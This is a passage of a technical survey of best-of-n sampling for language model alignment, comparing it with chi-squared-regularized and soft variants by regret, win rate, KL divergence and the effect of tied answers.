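Best-of-n has only one setting, n, which determines both how many answers the developer can choose from and how strongly the method trusts the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate the two. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument holds for every policy: the average reward error among its answers is at most $\sqrt{C(\pi)}\,\varepsilon$. They therefore penalize $C(\pi)$ directly and maximize

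$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)]-\frac{\beta}{2}\big(C(\pi)-1\big).$$

The quantity $\tfrac12(C(\pi)-1)$ is the chi-squared divergence from the base model, in a version with a factor of one half. The solution is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\max\left\{0,\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

with $\lambda$ set so that the probabilities add up to one. Where exponential tilting multiplies the base probability by an exponential of the reward, this policy uses a straight line, cut off at zero. An answer with an absurdly high score therefore gains much less. The method, which they call InferenceTimePessimism, samples from this policy as follows.

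1. Draw n answers from the base model, score them, and find the $\lambda$ at which the weights $\max\{0,(\hat r-\lambda)/\beta\}$ average one.
2. Take n answers in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.
3. If none is accepted, return one more draw from the base model.

With $\beta$ near $\varepsilon/\sqrt C$ and enough draws, the regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$, which matches the limit for all methods. For a fixed $\beta$, the guarantee also holds however much n increases. However, the method takes more computation than tuned best-of-n, because it needs a number of draws of order $1/\varepsilon$ rather than $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$. Setting $\beta$ by the formula also requires $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a developer seldom knows.

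Replacing best-of-n with the exponentially tilted policies of the KL frontier does not solve the problem. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof by their own group that a policy tilted by the proxy reward can fail to meet the same guarantee whatever the value of $\beta$. Their criticism therefore also applies to the KL frontier's way of trading reward against drift, so being close to that frontier does not protect best-of-n from it. Best-of-2, however, is itself a chi-squared-regularized policy when the proxy reward is the quantile score, because its density is $2u$, the straight line with $\lambda=0$ and $\beta=\tfrac12$.

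Soft best-of-n is a less drastic change. It draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of a constant times the proxy reward. Aminian and colleagues tested it on a 1-billion-parameter model, using a language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model, performance fell at large n, but soft best-of-n reduced the drop. Their theory identifies conditions under which soft best-of-n has a smaller upper bound on regret than best-of-n, but this doesn't show that its regret is smaller.

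### Experiments on questions with one right answer

Huang and colleagues compared their method with best-of-n on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and college-level questions in mathematics and chemistry (from MMLU). They generated about 20,000 answers per question with small open models, resampled from this pool, and used four reward models of between 1.4 billion and about 8 billion parameters. The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For the base model Mistral-7B, the accuracy changed by these percentages relative to a single draw:

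| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, chi-squared | MATH, best-of-8,192 | MATH, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1 | +4.2 | −20.1 | +10.3 |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5 | +25.4 | +47.5 | +46.2 |
| Llama-RM | +58.3 | +57.3 | +133.1 | +129.6 |
| ArmoRM | +63.7 | +53.2 | +102.1 | +91.4 |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-n gave worse answers than the base model, and the chi-squared method did not. With ArmoRM, the largest, best-of-n clearly beat the chi-squared method on GSM8K, even at n = 8,192. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the chi-squared method, because Huang and colleagues report it at its best $\beta$ while fixing n for best-of-n. They acknowledge that the two perform similarly once n is tuned too.

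Their own theory explains why. When answers are either right or wrong, an optimal policy is the base model restricted to its correct answers. If the base model is right with probability $p$, this policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, $1/p$, so none needs an exceptionally large increase. The chance that $n$ draws include no correct answer is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks exponentially instead of as $1/n$. With $p = 0.2$, for example, 30 draws include no correct answer only about once in 800 attempts. Best-of-n can therefore use a fairly small $n$, before the reward errors add up, and its regret is of order $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ up to a logarithm.

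More generally, this stronger guarantee holds whenever the ratio $\rho(y)/\pi_0(y)$ has a moderate upper limit across all answers. Huang and colleagues expect that limit to be very large under finer measures of quality, such as the correctness of a whole proof. These experiments are good evidence that best-of-n can over-optimize, but questions with binary rewards cannot show the gap between $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ and $\varepsilon$ that makes best-of-n suboptimal in Huang and colleagues' theory.

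### The same problem judged by win rate

Sriraman and Block object to both measures in this argument, average reward and squared error. Preference judgements determine only the order of the true rewards, so when they are the only data, neither measure has a clear meaning. Multiplying the reward model's scores by ten also changes the squared error, although best-of-n would still return the same answers. Sriraman and Block instead use the pairwise error $\delta$, which, without ties, is the share of pairs of base-model answers that the reward model puts in the wrong order.

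A small value of one error measure does not guarantee a small value of the other. Rescaling a perfect reward model leaves $\delta$ at zero but can make the squared error arbitrarily large. If many answers have almost equal true rewards, a little noise in the scores scrambles their order while the squared error stays tiny. A small $\delta$ also does not guarantee a small loss of average reward, because a few misordered answers may have much higher true rewards than the rest. Win rate and average reward can disagree even when the reward model is perfect. The reply therefore disputes whether Huang and colleagues' theorems are about the right quantity, not whether they are correct.

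Their Theorem 3 covers every n and every comparator. Up to a constant, the win-rate regret of best-of-n is at most

$$n\,\delta\log\frac1\delta+\mathcal E_M(\rho\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad M=\frac{n}{\log(1/\delta)}.$$

The first term is the damage from misordered pairs, and it grows in proportion to n. The second is a coverage term,

$$\mathcal E_M(\rho\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\max\left\{0,\frac{\rho(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-M\right\}\right].$$

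$\mathcal E_M$ measures how much of the comparator's probability lies above M times the base model's. Suppose the comparator always gives an answer from the best 1 percent of the base model's answers. It multiplies the probability of those answers by 100, so $\mathcal E_M$ is $1-M/100$ for M below 100 and zero for M of 100 or more.

The proof replaces the comparator with a capped version that never exceeds M times the base model's probability. This changes the comparator's win rate by at most $\mathcal E_M$. Judging the capped comparator by the proxy reward instead of the true reward changes its win rate by at most $M\delta$. Rejection sampling could simulate the capped comparator from n draws, with a failure probability of about $e^{-n/M}$. Best-of-n picks the draw with the highest proxy reward, so by that reward it does at least as well as the simulation. Judging best-of-n by the true reward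 instead of the proxy lowers its win rate by at most $n\delta$, because best-of-n raises no answer's probability by more than a factor of n. The theorem's choice of M makes $e^{-n/M}$ equal to $\delta$.

The last step also gives a guarantee with no unknown constants. If there are no ties, the true win rate of best-of-n is at least

$$\frac{n}{n+1}-n\delta.$$

The guaranteed win rate is highest when n is close to $1/\sqrt\delta-1$, where it equals $(1-\sqrt\delta)^2$. If the reward model misorders 1 percent of pairs, best-of-9 wins at least 81 percent of the time. In the example of the flawed answers, $\delta$ is about 0.002, and the guarantee peaks at 91 percent for n = 21, where the actual win rate is 93.5 percent. The guarantee weakens as $\delta$ grows. Once $\delta$ reaches 1/12, it does not exceed one half for any n, though best-of-n may still beat the base model.

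### In what sense best-of-n is optimal

Sriraman and Block match Theorem 3 with a lower bound for every method that only samples from the base model and queries the reward model. For any such method, there are a true reward, a reward model with pairwise error at most $\delta$ and a comparator for which the win-rate regret is at least a constant times

$$\inf_M\big\{M\delta+\mathcal E_M(\rho\,\|\,\pi_0)\big\}.$$

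The proof of the lower bound takes a small set of answers that the method rarely returns and raises their true reward without changing the proxy reward. This doesn't affect what the method returns, so it still rarely gives these answers, while the comparator gives them often. With a well-chosen n, the upper bound for best-of-n has the same form as this lower bound apart from a logarithm, so no method can have a much better guarantee. The paper also shows that, even with a perfect reward model, any method needs about M draws, up to logarithms, to match some comparators, where M is the largest factor by which the comparator raises an answer's probability.

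Theorem 3 concerns worst-case regret and holds only up to constants and logarithmic factors, so two methods that lose 5 and 20 percentage points in their worst cases could both count as optimal. At $\delta=0.01$, the factor $\log(1/\delta)$ alone is 4.6. The result that best-of-n comes within one percentage point of the frontier compares it with every policy at the same KL divergence and has no unknown constants, but it requires the reward model to rank responses correctly. Neither result implies the other, so Theorem 3 is not evidence that best-of-n stays within a point of the best possible true win rate when the reward model makes mistakes.

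Both theorems also take the base model as the opponent, but developers often compare a model with a stronger one. For such an opponent, Sriraman and Block multiply the error term by $L$, the largest ratio between the opponent's probability for an answer and the base model's. If the opponent gives answers that the base model would almost never give, $L$ may be so large that the guarantee is vacuous.

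### Sampling from the top 1/M

Tuned best-of-n is optimal in this sense, but a developer who sets n too high still loses. Sriraman and Block propose a simple remedy: draw n answers, rank them by proxy reward, and return one at random from the top $n/M$. As n grows, the rule approaches the base model restricted to its top $1/M$ of answers. No answer then becomes more than M times as likely, however many draws there are. The regret is at most a constant times

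$$\mathcal E_M(\rho\,\|\,\pi_0)+M\delta+\frac1n,$$

so extra draws can only improve the guarantee. In the example of the flawed answers, with M = 30 and a very large n, this rule returns a flawed answer 3 percent of the time and wins 95.4 percent of its comparisons. Best-of-30 returns flawed answers equally often and wins 93.9 percent, and best-of-1,000 wins only 36.8 percent.

The developer still has to choose M, which is no easier than choosing n. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the standard method where such protection is unnecessary. The top-quantile rule also uses more KL divergence than necessary for its win rate, since its limit is the rewind-and-repeat policy, whose win rate is well below the best possible for its KL divergence.

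Compared with the chi-squared method, the rule needs no estimate of $\lambda$ and no rejection step. It can also do better on win rate. For any factor, however large, Sriraman and Block construct a case in which the chi-squared method's regret exceeds the top-quantile policy's by that factor, with $\beta$ and M each set to its best value. So each side, using its own measure, has constructed a case in which the other's preferred method fails. Sriraman and Block's paper is purely theoretical and doesn't establish how often such cases arise with real reward models.

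### Choosing n

The formulas for the best n depend on the reward model's error and the comparator's coverage, which developers rarely know. Developers can't find the best n from the proxy reward either, because it can keep rising after accuracy starts to fall. In October 2026, Schweisthal and colleagues published results for three small models on GSM8K, using 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 test questions and a version of the OASST reward model. As n increased, the average proxy reward of the selected answer rose, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

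Measuring true quality at each n is the obvious solution, but it can be expensive. Khalaf and colleagues had already proposed setting n at the peak of the true reward, which requires a true reward for every sampled answer. Schweisthal and colleagues need only one answer with a known true reward per prompt, such as a logged reply that a user rated. For each candidate n, they average the following quantity over the prompts:

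$$\hat\mu(\text{best-of-}n)+w_n(y)\,\big(r^*(y)-\hat\mu(y)\big).$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is a model's prediction of the true reward, $y$ is the logged answer, and $w_n(y)$ is the factor by which best-of-n changes its probability. The first term averages the predictions over the answers that best-of-n would return, so on its own it would include any errors in them. The second term corrects these errors on average by comparing predicted and actual rewards on the logged answers, with most weight on those that best-of-n would favour. In a simulation with deliberately bad predictions, the first term alone was off by 0.369 at n = 256, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correction reduced the bias to 0.003.

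The estimates get much noisier as n grows. In the same simulation, the 95 percent confidence interval was 0.052 wide at n = 8 and 0.455 wide at n = 256. At n = 256, if there are no ties, almost two thirds of the total weight falls on the top 1/256 of logged answers, or about four in every thousand, so a handful of ratings largely determines the result.

Choosing the n with the highest estimate can therefore favor an n whose estimate is too high by chance. Schweisthal and colleagues propose a more cautious rule called Safe Improvement. It computes a lower confidence limit on the gain over a single draw for all candidate values of n at once, picks the n with the highest limit, and uses n = 1 if no limit is above zero. With enough logged prompts, the probability that the selected n does at least as well as the base model is close to the chosen confidence level or higher. In tests on GSM8K with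 the model Qwen3.5-4B and the OASST reward model, always using n = 256 often lowered accuracy. Picking the highest corrected estimate did so less often, and Safe Improvement less often still. The rule sets one n for all prompts, so that n can still be too large for some of them.

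## Win rate and average reward can disagree

Even with a perfect reward model, best-of-n can fall well short of the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so applying an increasing function to them, such as cubing, doesn't change the answer it returns, its win rate or its KL divergence. The policies with the highest average reward for their KL divergence are proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$, so they depend on the size of each reward. The share of the possible gain in average reward that best-of-n obtains therefore depends on how the rewards are distributed. In the examples below, it ranges from about a tenth to the whole.

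These examples assume that the reward used for selection is the true reward. Unless stated otherwise, they also assume no ties, so the earlier formulas for the win rate and KL divergence of best-of-n hold.

### Normally distributed rewards

Suppose the rewards of the base model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying its density by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean that is higher by $\sigma^2/\beta$. Two normal distributions whose means differ by $s$ have a KL divergence of $s^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so the largest possible gain in average reward is

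$$s=\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The gain from best-of-n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, multiplied by $\sigma$.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n gain (in σ) | Highest possible gain (in σ) | Share | Best-of-n win rate | Win rate of the reward-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.564 | 0.622 | 91% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 0.636 | 1.029 | 1.128 | 91% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
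| 16 | 1.835 | 1.766 | 1.916 | 92% | 94.1% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 3.615 | 2.508 | 2.689 | 93% | 99.0% | 97.1% |

Best-of-n does fairly well on average reward, but its shortfall there shrinks much more slowly as n grows than its shortfall in win rate. Best-of-8 has 19 percent more KL divergence than its average reward requires, but only 0.6 percent more than its win rate requires. At n = 2, the reward-optimal policy is slightly better on both measures. From n = 4 on, best-of-n has the higher win rate and the reward-optimal policy has the higher average reward.

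The square root in the formula also applies to some rewards that are not normally distributed. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that no policy can raise the average reward by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ when the base model's rewards are sub-Gaussian. This means that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, or formally that $\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{t(r-\bar r)}]\le t^2\sigma^2/2$ for every $t$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward under the base model. The Gibbs inequality then limits the gain to $\mathrm{KL}/t+t\sigma^2/2$, and setting $t=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$ gives the bound. No training algorithm can exceed it unless the rewards have heavier tails.

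Best-of-n also loses average reward because rewards vary more on some prompts than on others. The reward-optimal policy uses the same $\beta$ on every prompt, so its KL divergence on a prompt, $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, is proportional to the variance of the rewards there. If $\sigma$ is 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the rest, the KL divergence is nine times as large on the second half. Best-of-4 has the same KL divergence on both halves and achieves only 82 percent of the possible gain in average reward.

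### A rare prize

Now suppose that 1 percent of the answers have rewards of about 1 and the rest have rewards near 0, with tiny differences so that no two answers tie. A hard programming task is roughly like this if most attempts fail and the failures differ only in neatness. Best-of-4 returns a high-reward answer whenever at least one of its four draws is one, which happens with probability $1-0.99^4$, or about 3.9 percent.

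The reward-optimal policy raises the probability of a prize to some $q$ and leaves the relative probabilities of the other answers almost unchanged. At the KL divergence of best-of-4,

$$q\log\frac{q}{0.01}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0.99}=0.636,$$

which gives $q=0.261$. So at the same drift it returns a prize 26 percent of the time, and best-of-4 achieves only 12 percent of the possible gain in average reward. Yet the reward-optimal policy has a win rate of just 62.6 percent, against 80 percent for best-of-4. In a direct contest between the two, best-of-4 wins 60 percent of the time.

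Best-of-4 loses so much reward because nearly all of its KL divergence comes from sorting worthless answers. A different rule avoids this by drawing 30 answers and returning a prize if there is one, or the first draw if there isn't. It returns a prize 26 percent of the time with a KL divergence of 0.633 nats. Best-of-30 returns one equally often, but its KL divergence is 2.43 nats because it also picks the neatest failure when every draw fails.

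But the better rule needs 30 draws. With four draws, no selection method can return a prize more than 3.9 percent of the time. More generally, best-of-n has the highest average reward of any rule that must choose from the same n draws, whatever the sizes of the rewards. The rare prize is a reason to prefer another rule over best-of-n only if drift, rather than computation, is the main constraint.

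A milder example comes from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). The base model has three possible answers, with probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Draws often repeat an answer, so the KL divergence has to be computed directly. Best-of-4 has an average reward of 0.239, while the frontier at the same KL divergence is 0.318. At n = 10 the figures are 0.419 and 0.534. Best-of-n comes close to the frontier only around n = 50, where the figures are 0.770 and 0.778.

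The paper's remedy is soft best-of-n, with $r/\beta$ in the exponent. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the reward-optimal policy from soft best-of-n is at most

$$\frac1n\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right).$$

For fixed $\beta$, soft best-of-n therefore approaches the frontier as n grows. In the three-answer example, $\beta\approx0.336$ gives the reward-optimal policy the same drift as best-of-4, and with 100 draws soft best-of-n comes within 0.044 nats of that policy. This remedy also takes many more draws, and it needs rewards whose sizes are meaningful, not just their order.

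### Rewards for which best-of-n is exactly optimal

Best-of-n tilts the base model by $(n-1)\log u$, so it coincides with the reward-optimal policy only if the reward is $b+\beta(n-1)\log u$ for some constant $b$. Since $u$ is the share of answers with a lower reward, this fixes the distribution function of the rewards:

$$F(r)=e^{(r-b)/s}\quad\text{for } r\le b,\qquad s=\beta(n-1).$$

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that, when rewards are distinct, best-of-n is exactly reward-optimal if and only if the rewards follow a shifted exponential distribution. In this distribution, the reward has a ceiling at $b$, and the amount by which an answer falls short of it is exponentially distributed with mean $s$. Half the answers are within $0.69s$ of the ceiling, and 5 percent are more than $3s$ below it. Best-of-n is then optimal for every n, with $\beta=s/(n-1)$.

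A real model has a finite vocabulary, so the match cannot be exact. With $d$ equally likely answers and the same logarithmic reward, the KL divergence between the two policies is about $n/\big(8(n-2)d^2\big)$ for n of at least 4, according to the paper. For n = 10 and $d$ = 1,000, this is less than a millionth of a nat.

The logarithm also explains the other cases, because the correlation formula used earlier for win rate near the base model works for any reward. For n near 1, best-of-n achieves a share of the possible gain equal to the correlation between $r$ and $\log u$. This correlation is 1 for the shifted exponential, 0.90 for normal rewards, 0.87 for the quantile score itself, and 0.10 for the rare prize. The rare prize has the lowest value because best-of-n suits rewards with a ceiling and a long tail of bad answers, and the rare prize has the opposite shape.

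This may explain a result that Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) report in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. They generated random base distributions over more than 1,000 answers and used the logarithm of a second random distribution as the reward. For every n up to 1,000, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the reward-optimal policy stayed within 0.01 nats. If they made the second distribution by rescaling uniform random numbers, its logarithm is a shifted exponential variable, and we should expect such close agreement. The result would then be weak evidence about rewards with other distributions.

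Best-of-n is also exactly on the reward frontier when rewards take only two values and it breaks ties at random, though the theorem doesn't cover this case because it excludes ties. Best-of-n then multiplies the probability of every right answer by one factor and that of every wrong answer by another, just as exponential tilting does. So if the failures in the rare-prize example were all worth exactly nothing, best-of-4 would lie on the reward frontier. It would still find the prize 3.9 percent of the time, but its KL divergence would be 0.025 nats instead of 0.636, and its win rate would be 51.5 percent instead of 80. In the original example, the rest of the win rate and nearly all of the KL divergence come from differences among failures that have no practical value.

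### Long answers

A separate line of work argues that best-of-n approaches the reward frontier as answers get longer. Yang and colleagues assume that the base model draws each of $m$ tokens independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum of token rewards. They allow the reward-optimal policy a drift of $\delta$ nats per token, set $n=e^{m\delta}$, and prove that

$$\frac1m\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{best-of-}n\,\|\,\pi^*)\to0\quad\text{as } m\to\infty.$$

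The average reward per token also becomes the same. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the result to Markov sequences, in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The reward must still be a sum of local terms, so the result doesn't cover a reward model that scores an argument as a whole.

The limit requires an enormous n. In a three-token example, Yang and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.11 and found that best-of-3 already used the tokens in nearly the optimal proportions in 10-token answers. At the same $\delta$, a 100-token answer needs about 60,000 draws, and a 1,000-token answer needs a 48-digit number of draws. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* derives the same exponential growth in n from the law of large numbers, because the average token reward of a long answer is rarely far from its mean. With independent token rewards between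 0 and 1, raising that average by 0.1 over 1,000 tokens takes roughly $e^{20}$ draws, or almost 500 million. Selecting token by token would take far less computation, but the reward model would have to score every candidate token.

For a practical n, a sum of many independent token rewards is close to normally distributed, so best-of-n achieves about the 91 to 93 percent found above rather than the limiting value of 100 percent.

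Dividing by $m$ also hides a difference between the two policies that can keep growing as n increases. With normal rewards, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the reward-optimal policy at equal drift is 0.04 nats at n = 2, 0.49 at n = 100 and 0.67 at n = 1,000. It grows without limit, roughly as $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\log n$, even as the share of the possible gain approaches 1.

Mroueh gives a bound for finite n that doesn't divide by length. For rewards between $-M$ and $M$ and a permitted drift of $\log n$ nats, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the reward-optimal policy is at most

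$$\sqrt{2\pi}\,\frac{M}{\beta}\,\frac{e^{2M/\beta}-1}{\sqrt n}.$$

This bound can be very large because $\beta$ has to fall as the permitted drift rises. For the rare prize with n = 4, it is more than 200 nats, which is too large to be useful.

### Whether the size of a reward means anything

These examples matter only if one reward can meaningfully be ten times another. Preference judgements are ordinal, meaning they give only an order, whereas cardinal data also give sizes. Gui and colleagues choose win rate for this reason, as do Sriraman and Block, who call expected reward "a somewhat artificial construct" in settings where nobody observes the reward directly.

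Developers usually infer the size of reward differences from how often people choose each answer, using the Bradley–Terry model, which works badly for large differences. Under this model, people should choose the worse answer about once in 22,000 comparisons when the difference is 10 and about once in 163,000 when it is 12, so distinguishing the two takes an enormous number of judgements. Sriraman and Block note that the data needed can grow exponentially with the largest reward. They also point out that the earlier proofs against best-of-n rely on answers that are rare under the base model but have a high reward, and such answers barely affect win rate. The rare prize is one of these answers, and preference data are least accurate for rewards of that size.

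Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, start from the same limitation but draw the opposite conclusion, that developers should collect different data. They prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons between answers can always select the model the developer would most prefer. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, and another improves style on two prompts, each worth 0.2. The second model wins on two of the three prompts. Bradley–Terry does not help, because it infers importance from how often people prefer each answer, and nearly everyone will prefer both the safe medical advice and the text without a spelling mistake.

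Such trade-offs occur in training. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the overall loss fell, but 27 percent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

To measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another, Whitfill and Slocum asked them how much they would pay to replace one with the other. Five people made more than 25,000 such judgements, and reported that each took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing the better answer. A model trained on these sums predicted held-out sums with 56 percent less squared error than one trained with DPO. This is reasonable evidence that the sums aren't just noise, but a model trained to predict willingness to pay should be better at predicting it. It doesn't show that stated sums of money are the right scale for measuring how bad a medical error is. Whitfill and Slocum also report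 better results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, though these benchmarks are also based on preferences.

The ordinal argument is right about what preference data can reveal, but win rate still makes an assumption about the sizes of differences. Win rate is the average of $u$, so it treats a move from the 1st to the 2nd percentile as worth the same as a move from the 98th to the 99th, even if one prevents an injury and the other only removes a comma. The base model's output distribution sets this scale. In the rare-prize example, 99 percent of the scale covers differences that nobody cares about.

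Some conclusions require only a ranking of answers. Mroueh shows that best-of-n is at least as good as the base model at every quantile of the reward, so its average reward is at least as high under any increasing scale. A ranking is also enough to choose among the draws for a single prompt. The sizes of reward differences matter when a developer decides how far to let the model drift from the base model, or which prompts should get more drift or more draws. For example, ranking the answers within each prompt isn't enough to decide whether a medical question should get 50 draws and a request for a limerick two.

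Large losses can also favor best-of-n. Suppose the worst 1 percent of answers to a prompt are dangerous. Best-of-4 returns a dangerous answer only if all four draws are dangerous, which happens once in 100 million times. The policy with the highest win rate at the same KL divergence returns one about once in 2,700 times. That policy's win rate is 0.4 percentage points higher than best-of-4's, but a developer who gives heavy weight to avoiding danger would choose best-of-4.

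## Tied and repeated answers

If answers repeat or rewards tie, $n/(n+1)$ and $\log n-(n-1)/n$ are upper bounds on the win rate and KL divergence of best-of-n rather than exact values, as Beirami and colleagues prove. The error is negligible when every answer is rare. It is large for a question like "What is the capital of France?", for which a model has few likely answers, and for a pass/fail reward, which gives all passing answers the same score. In such cases, the win rate of best-of-n is usually still close to the best possible for its KL divergence, but it can fall short by more than one percentage point.

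### The best-of-n distribution with ties

Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a base-model answer scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns $y$ if all n draws score no higher than $y$ but not all of them score lower. If every answer has a different reward, this gives

$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n.$$

If different answers share a reward and best-of-n breaks ties at random, the formula gives the total probability of the tied group. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of every answer in the group by the same factor, so the group can be treated as a single repeated answer when calculating win rate and KL divergence. A model scored by a pass/fail check therefore gives the same results as one with only two possible answers, even if it never writes the same text twice.

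Suppose a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws are worse, which has probability $2^{-n}$. The quantile scores are 1/4 for the worse answer and 3/4 for the better one, so the win rate is $\tfrac34-2^{-(n+1)}$. As n grows, the win rate approaches 75 percent, because a policy that always gives the better answer ties with half of the base model's answers. The KL divergence approaches $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats, while the formula $\log n-(n-1)/n$ grows without limit.

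Best-of-n is exactly on the frontier here for every n. With two answers, a policy is fully described by the probability of the better one, and each KL divergence allows only one such probability above one half. The same holds for any pass/fail reward. If a draw passes with probability $p$ and best-of-n passes with probability $q=1-(1-p)^n$, the win rate is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(q-p)$. For best-of-4 the figures are these:

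| Chance that one draw passes | Chance that best-of-4 passes | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate for very large n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 51.5% | 0.025 | 99.5% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 62.2% | 0.217 | 95% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 71.9% | 0.459 | 75% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 55.0% | 0.105 | 55% |

Without ties, best-of-4 would have a win rate of 80 percent and a KL divergence of 0.636 nats.

These win rates assume that a tie counts as half a win. Gui and colleagues define a win as scoring at least as high as the opponent, so a tie counts as a full win. By that definition, a model with two equally likely answers wins against itself 75 percent of the time. The choice doesn't matter if ties are rare, but published win rates on short-answer tasks are comparable only if they count ties the same way.

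With three possible answers, best-of-n can fall below the frontier. Beirami and colleagues consider a model whose answers, from worst to best, have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Their definition gives quantile scores of 0.15, 0.6 and 0.95, though they print different values for the first two. Best-of-4 returns the three answers with probabilities 0.008, 0.648 and 0.344. Its win rate is 71.7 percent at a KL divergence of 0.445 nats, where the best possible is 72.4 percent. The gap is 0.8 points before rounding, slightly larger than the tie-free gap of about 0.6 points at the same KL divergence.

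### Why the tie-free frontier is still a ceiling

A policy cannot exceed the tie-free frontier even when answers tie. We can show this by attaching a random tag $v$, uniform between 0 and 1, to every answer and letting the higher tag win when two rewards are equal. Each repeated answer then becomes many answers that differ only in their tags. Tagged answers never tie, so the tie-free results apply to them. The quantile score of a tagged answer is $F^-+pv$, where $p=F-F^-$ is the probability of its tied group.

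Now take any policy for the original model and tag its answers at random too.

- Its KL divergence stays the same, because the tags have the same distribution under the policy and the base model.
- Its win rate stays the same, because the average of $F^-+pv$ over the tags is $F^-+p/2$, the original quantile score.

Every policy therefore has a tie-free counterpart with the same win rate and KL divergence, so no policy can exceed the tie-free frontier. In the three-answer example, that frontier is at a win rate of 76.0 percent, but the highest attainable win rate is 72.4 percent.

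The two upper bounds also follow from the tags. If best-of-n uses the tags to break ties, its win rate is exactly $n/(n+1)$ and its KL divergence is exactly $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Ordinary best-of-n returns the same answers but ignores the tags. Discarding information cannot increase a KL divergence, so its KL divergence is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Its win rate is at most $n/(n+1)$, because it no longer gains from picking the higher tag among tied answers.

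### How rare the answers must be

Write $S=\sum_y\pi_0(y)^2$ for the probability that two draws from the base model are the same. For distinct rewards, Beirami and colleagues prove that

$$\begin{aligned}\frac{n}{n+1}-W_n&\le\frac{n-1}{2}\,S,\\ \log n-\frac{n-1}{n}-\mathrm{KL}_n&\le2n(n-1)\,S.\end{aligned}$$

$S$ is at most the probability of the most likely answer. The win-rate formula is therefore accurate if $n$ times that probability is small, and the KL formula is accurate if $n^2$ times it is small. If no answer has a probability above one in 10,000, the win rate of best-of-16 is within 0.08 percentage points of $16/17$, and the KL formula is at most 0.05 nats too high. Gui and colleagues halve this bound on the KL formula's error in an appendix.

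The bounds greatly overstate the errors when many answers are about equally likely. For $N$ equally likely answers and $n$ well below $N$, expanding the exact expressions gives errors of about $n/(12N^2)$ in win rate and, for $n \ge 3$, roughly $n^2/(24N^2)$ nats in KL divergence. With 100 answers and $n = 16$, the errors are about 0.01 percentage points and 0.001 nats, whereas the bounds are 7.5 percentage points and 4.8 nats. So the tie-free formulas can work well even with 100 possible answers, provided that none dominates.

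The formulas fail once n is large enough that the best answer appears repeatedly among the samples. If that answer has probability $\varepsilon$, the KL divergence cannot exceed $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and the win rate cannot exceed $1-\varepsilon/2$. The formulas can also be inaccurate when the best answer is rare. In another of Beirami and colleagues' examples, the best of five answers has probability 0.0001 and the other four are equally likely. At n = 100, best-of-n almost always returns the second-best answer, and the KL divergence is 1.41 nats, while the formula gives 3.62.

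Beirami and colleagues also tested four prompts on Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. For the question about the capital of France, the formula was well above their estimates by n of about 20. The researchers chose the prompts by hand, and in one version of the test the reward was the answer's own likelihood, which makes the best answer the most common one. The test shows that this gap can occur with a real model, but not how often it does.

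### The gap can exceed one percentage point

The tie-free ceiling and the win-rate bound together imply that best-of-n falls below the frontier by at most the tie-free gap for the same n plus $\tfrac{n-1}{2}S$. For n = 8 and a model that gives no single answer with probability above 1 in 1,000, this limit is 0.08 + 0.35 = 0.43 percentage points. For a model with one dominant answer, the limit is too loose to be useful.

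The one-point result itself does not extend to every such model. Suppose a model gives the same stock answer 60 percent of the time. The rest of its answers are all different and individually rare, half of them better than the stock answer and half worse. The two policies divide their answers as follows:

| Policy | Worse answers | Stock answer | Better answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 60% | 20% | 50.0% |
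| Best-of-2 | 4% | 60% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Best possible at the same KL divergence | 7% | 51% | 42% | 64.2% |

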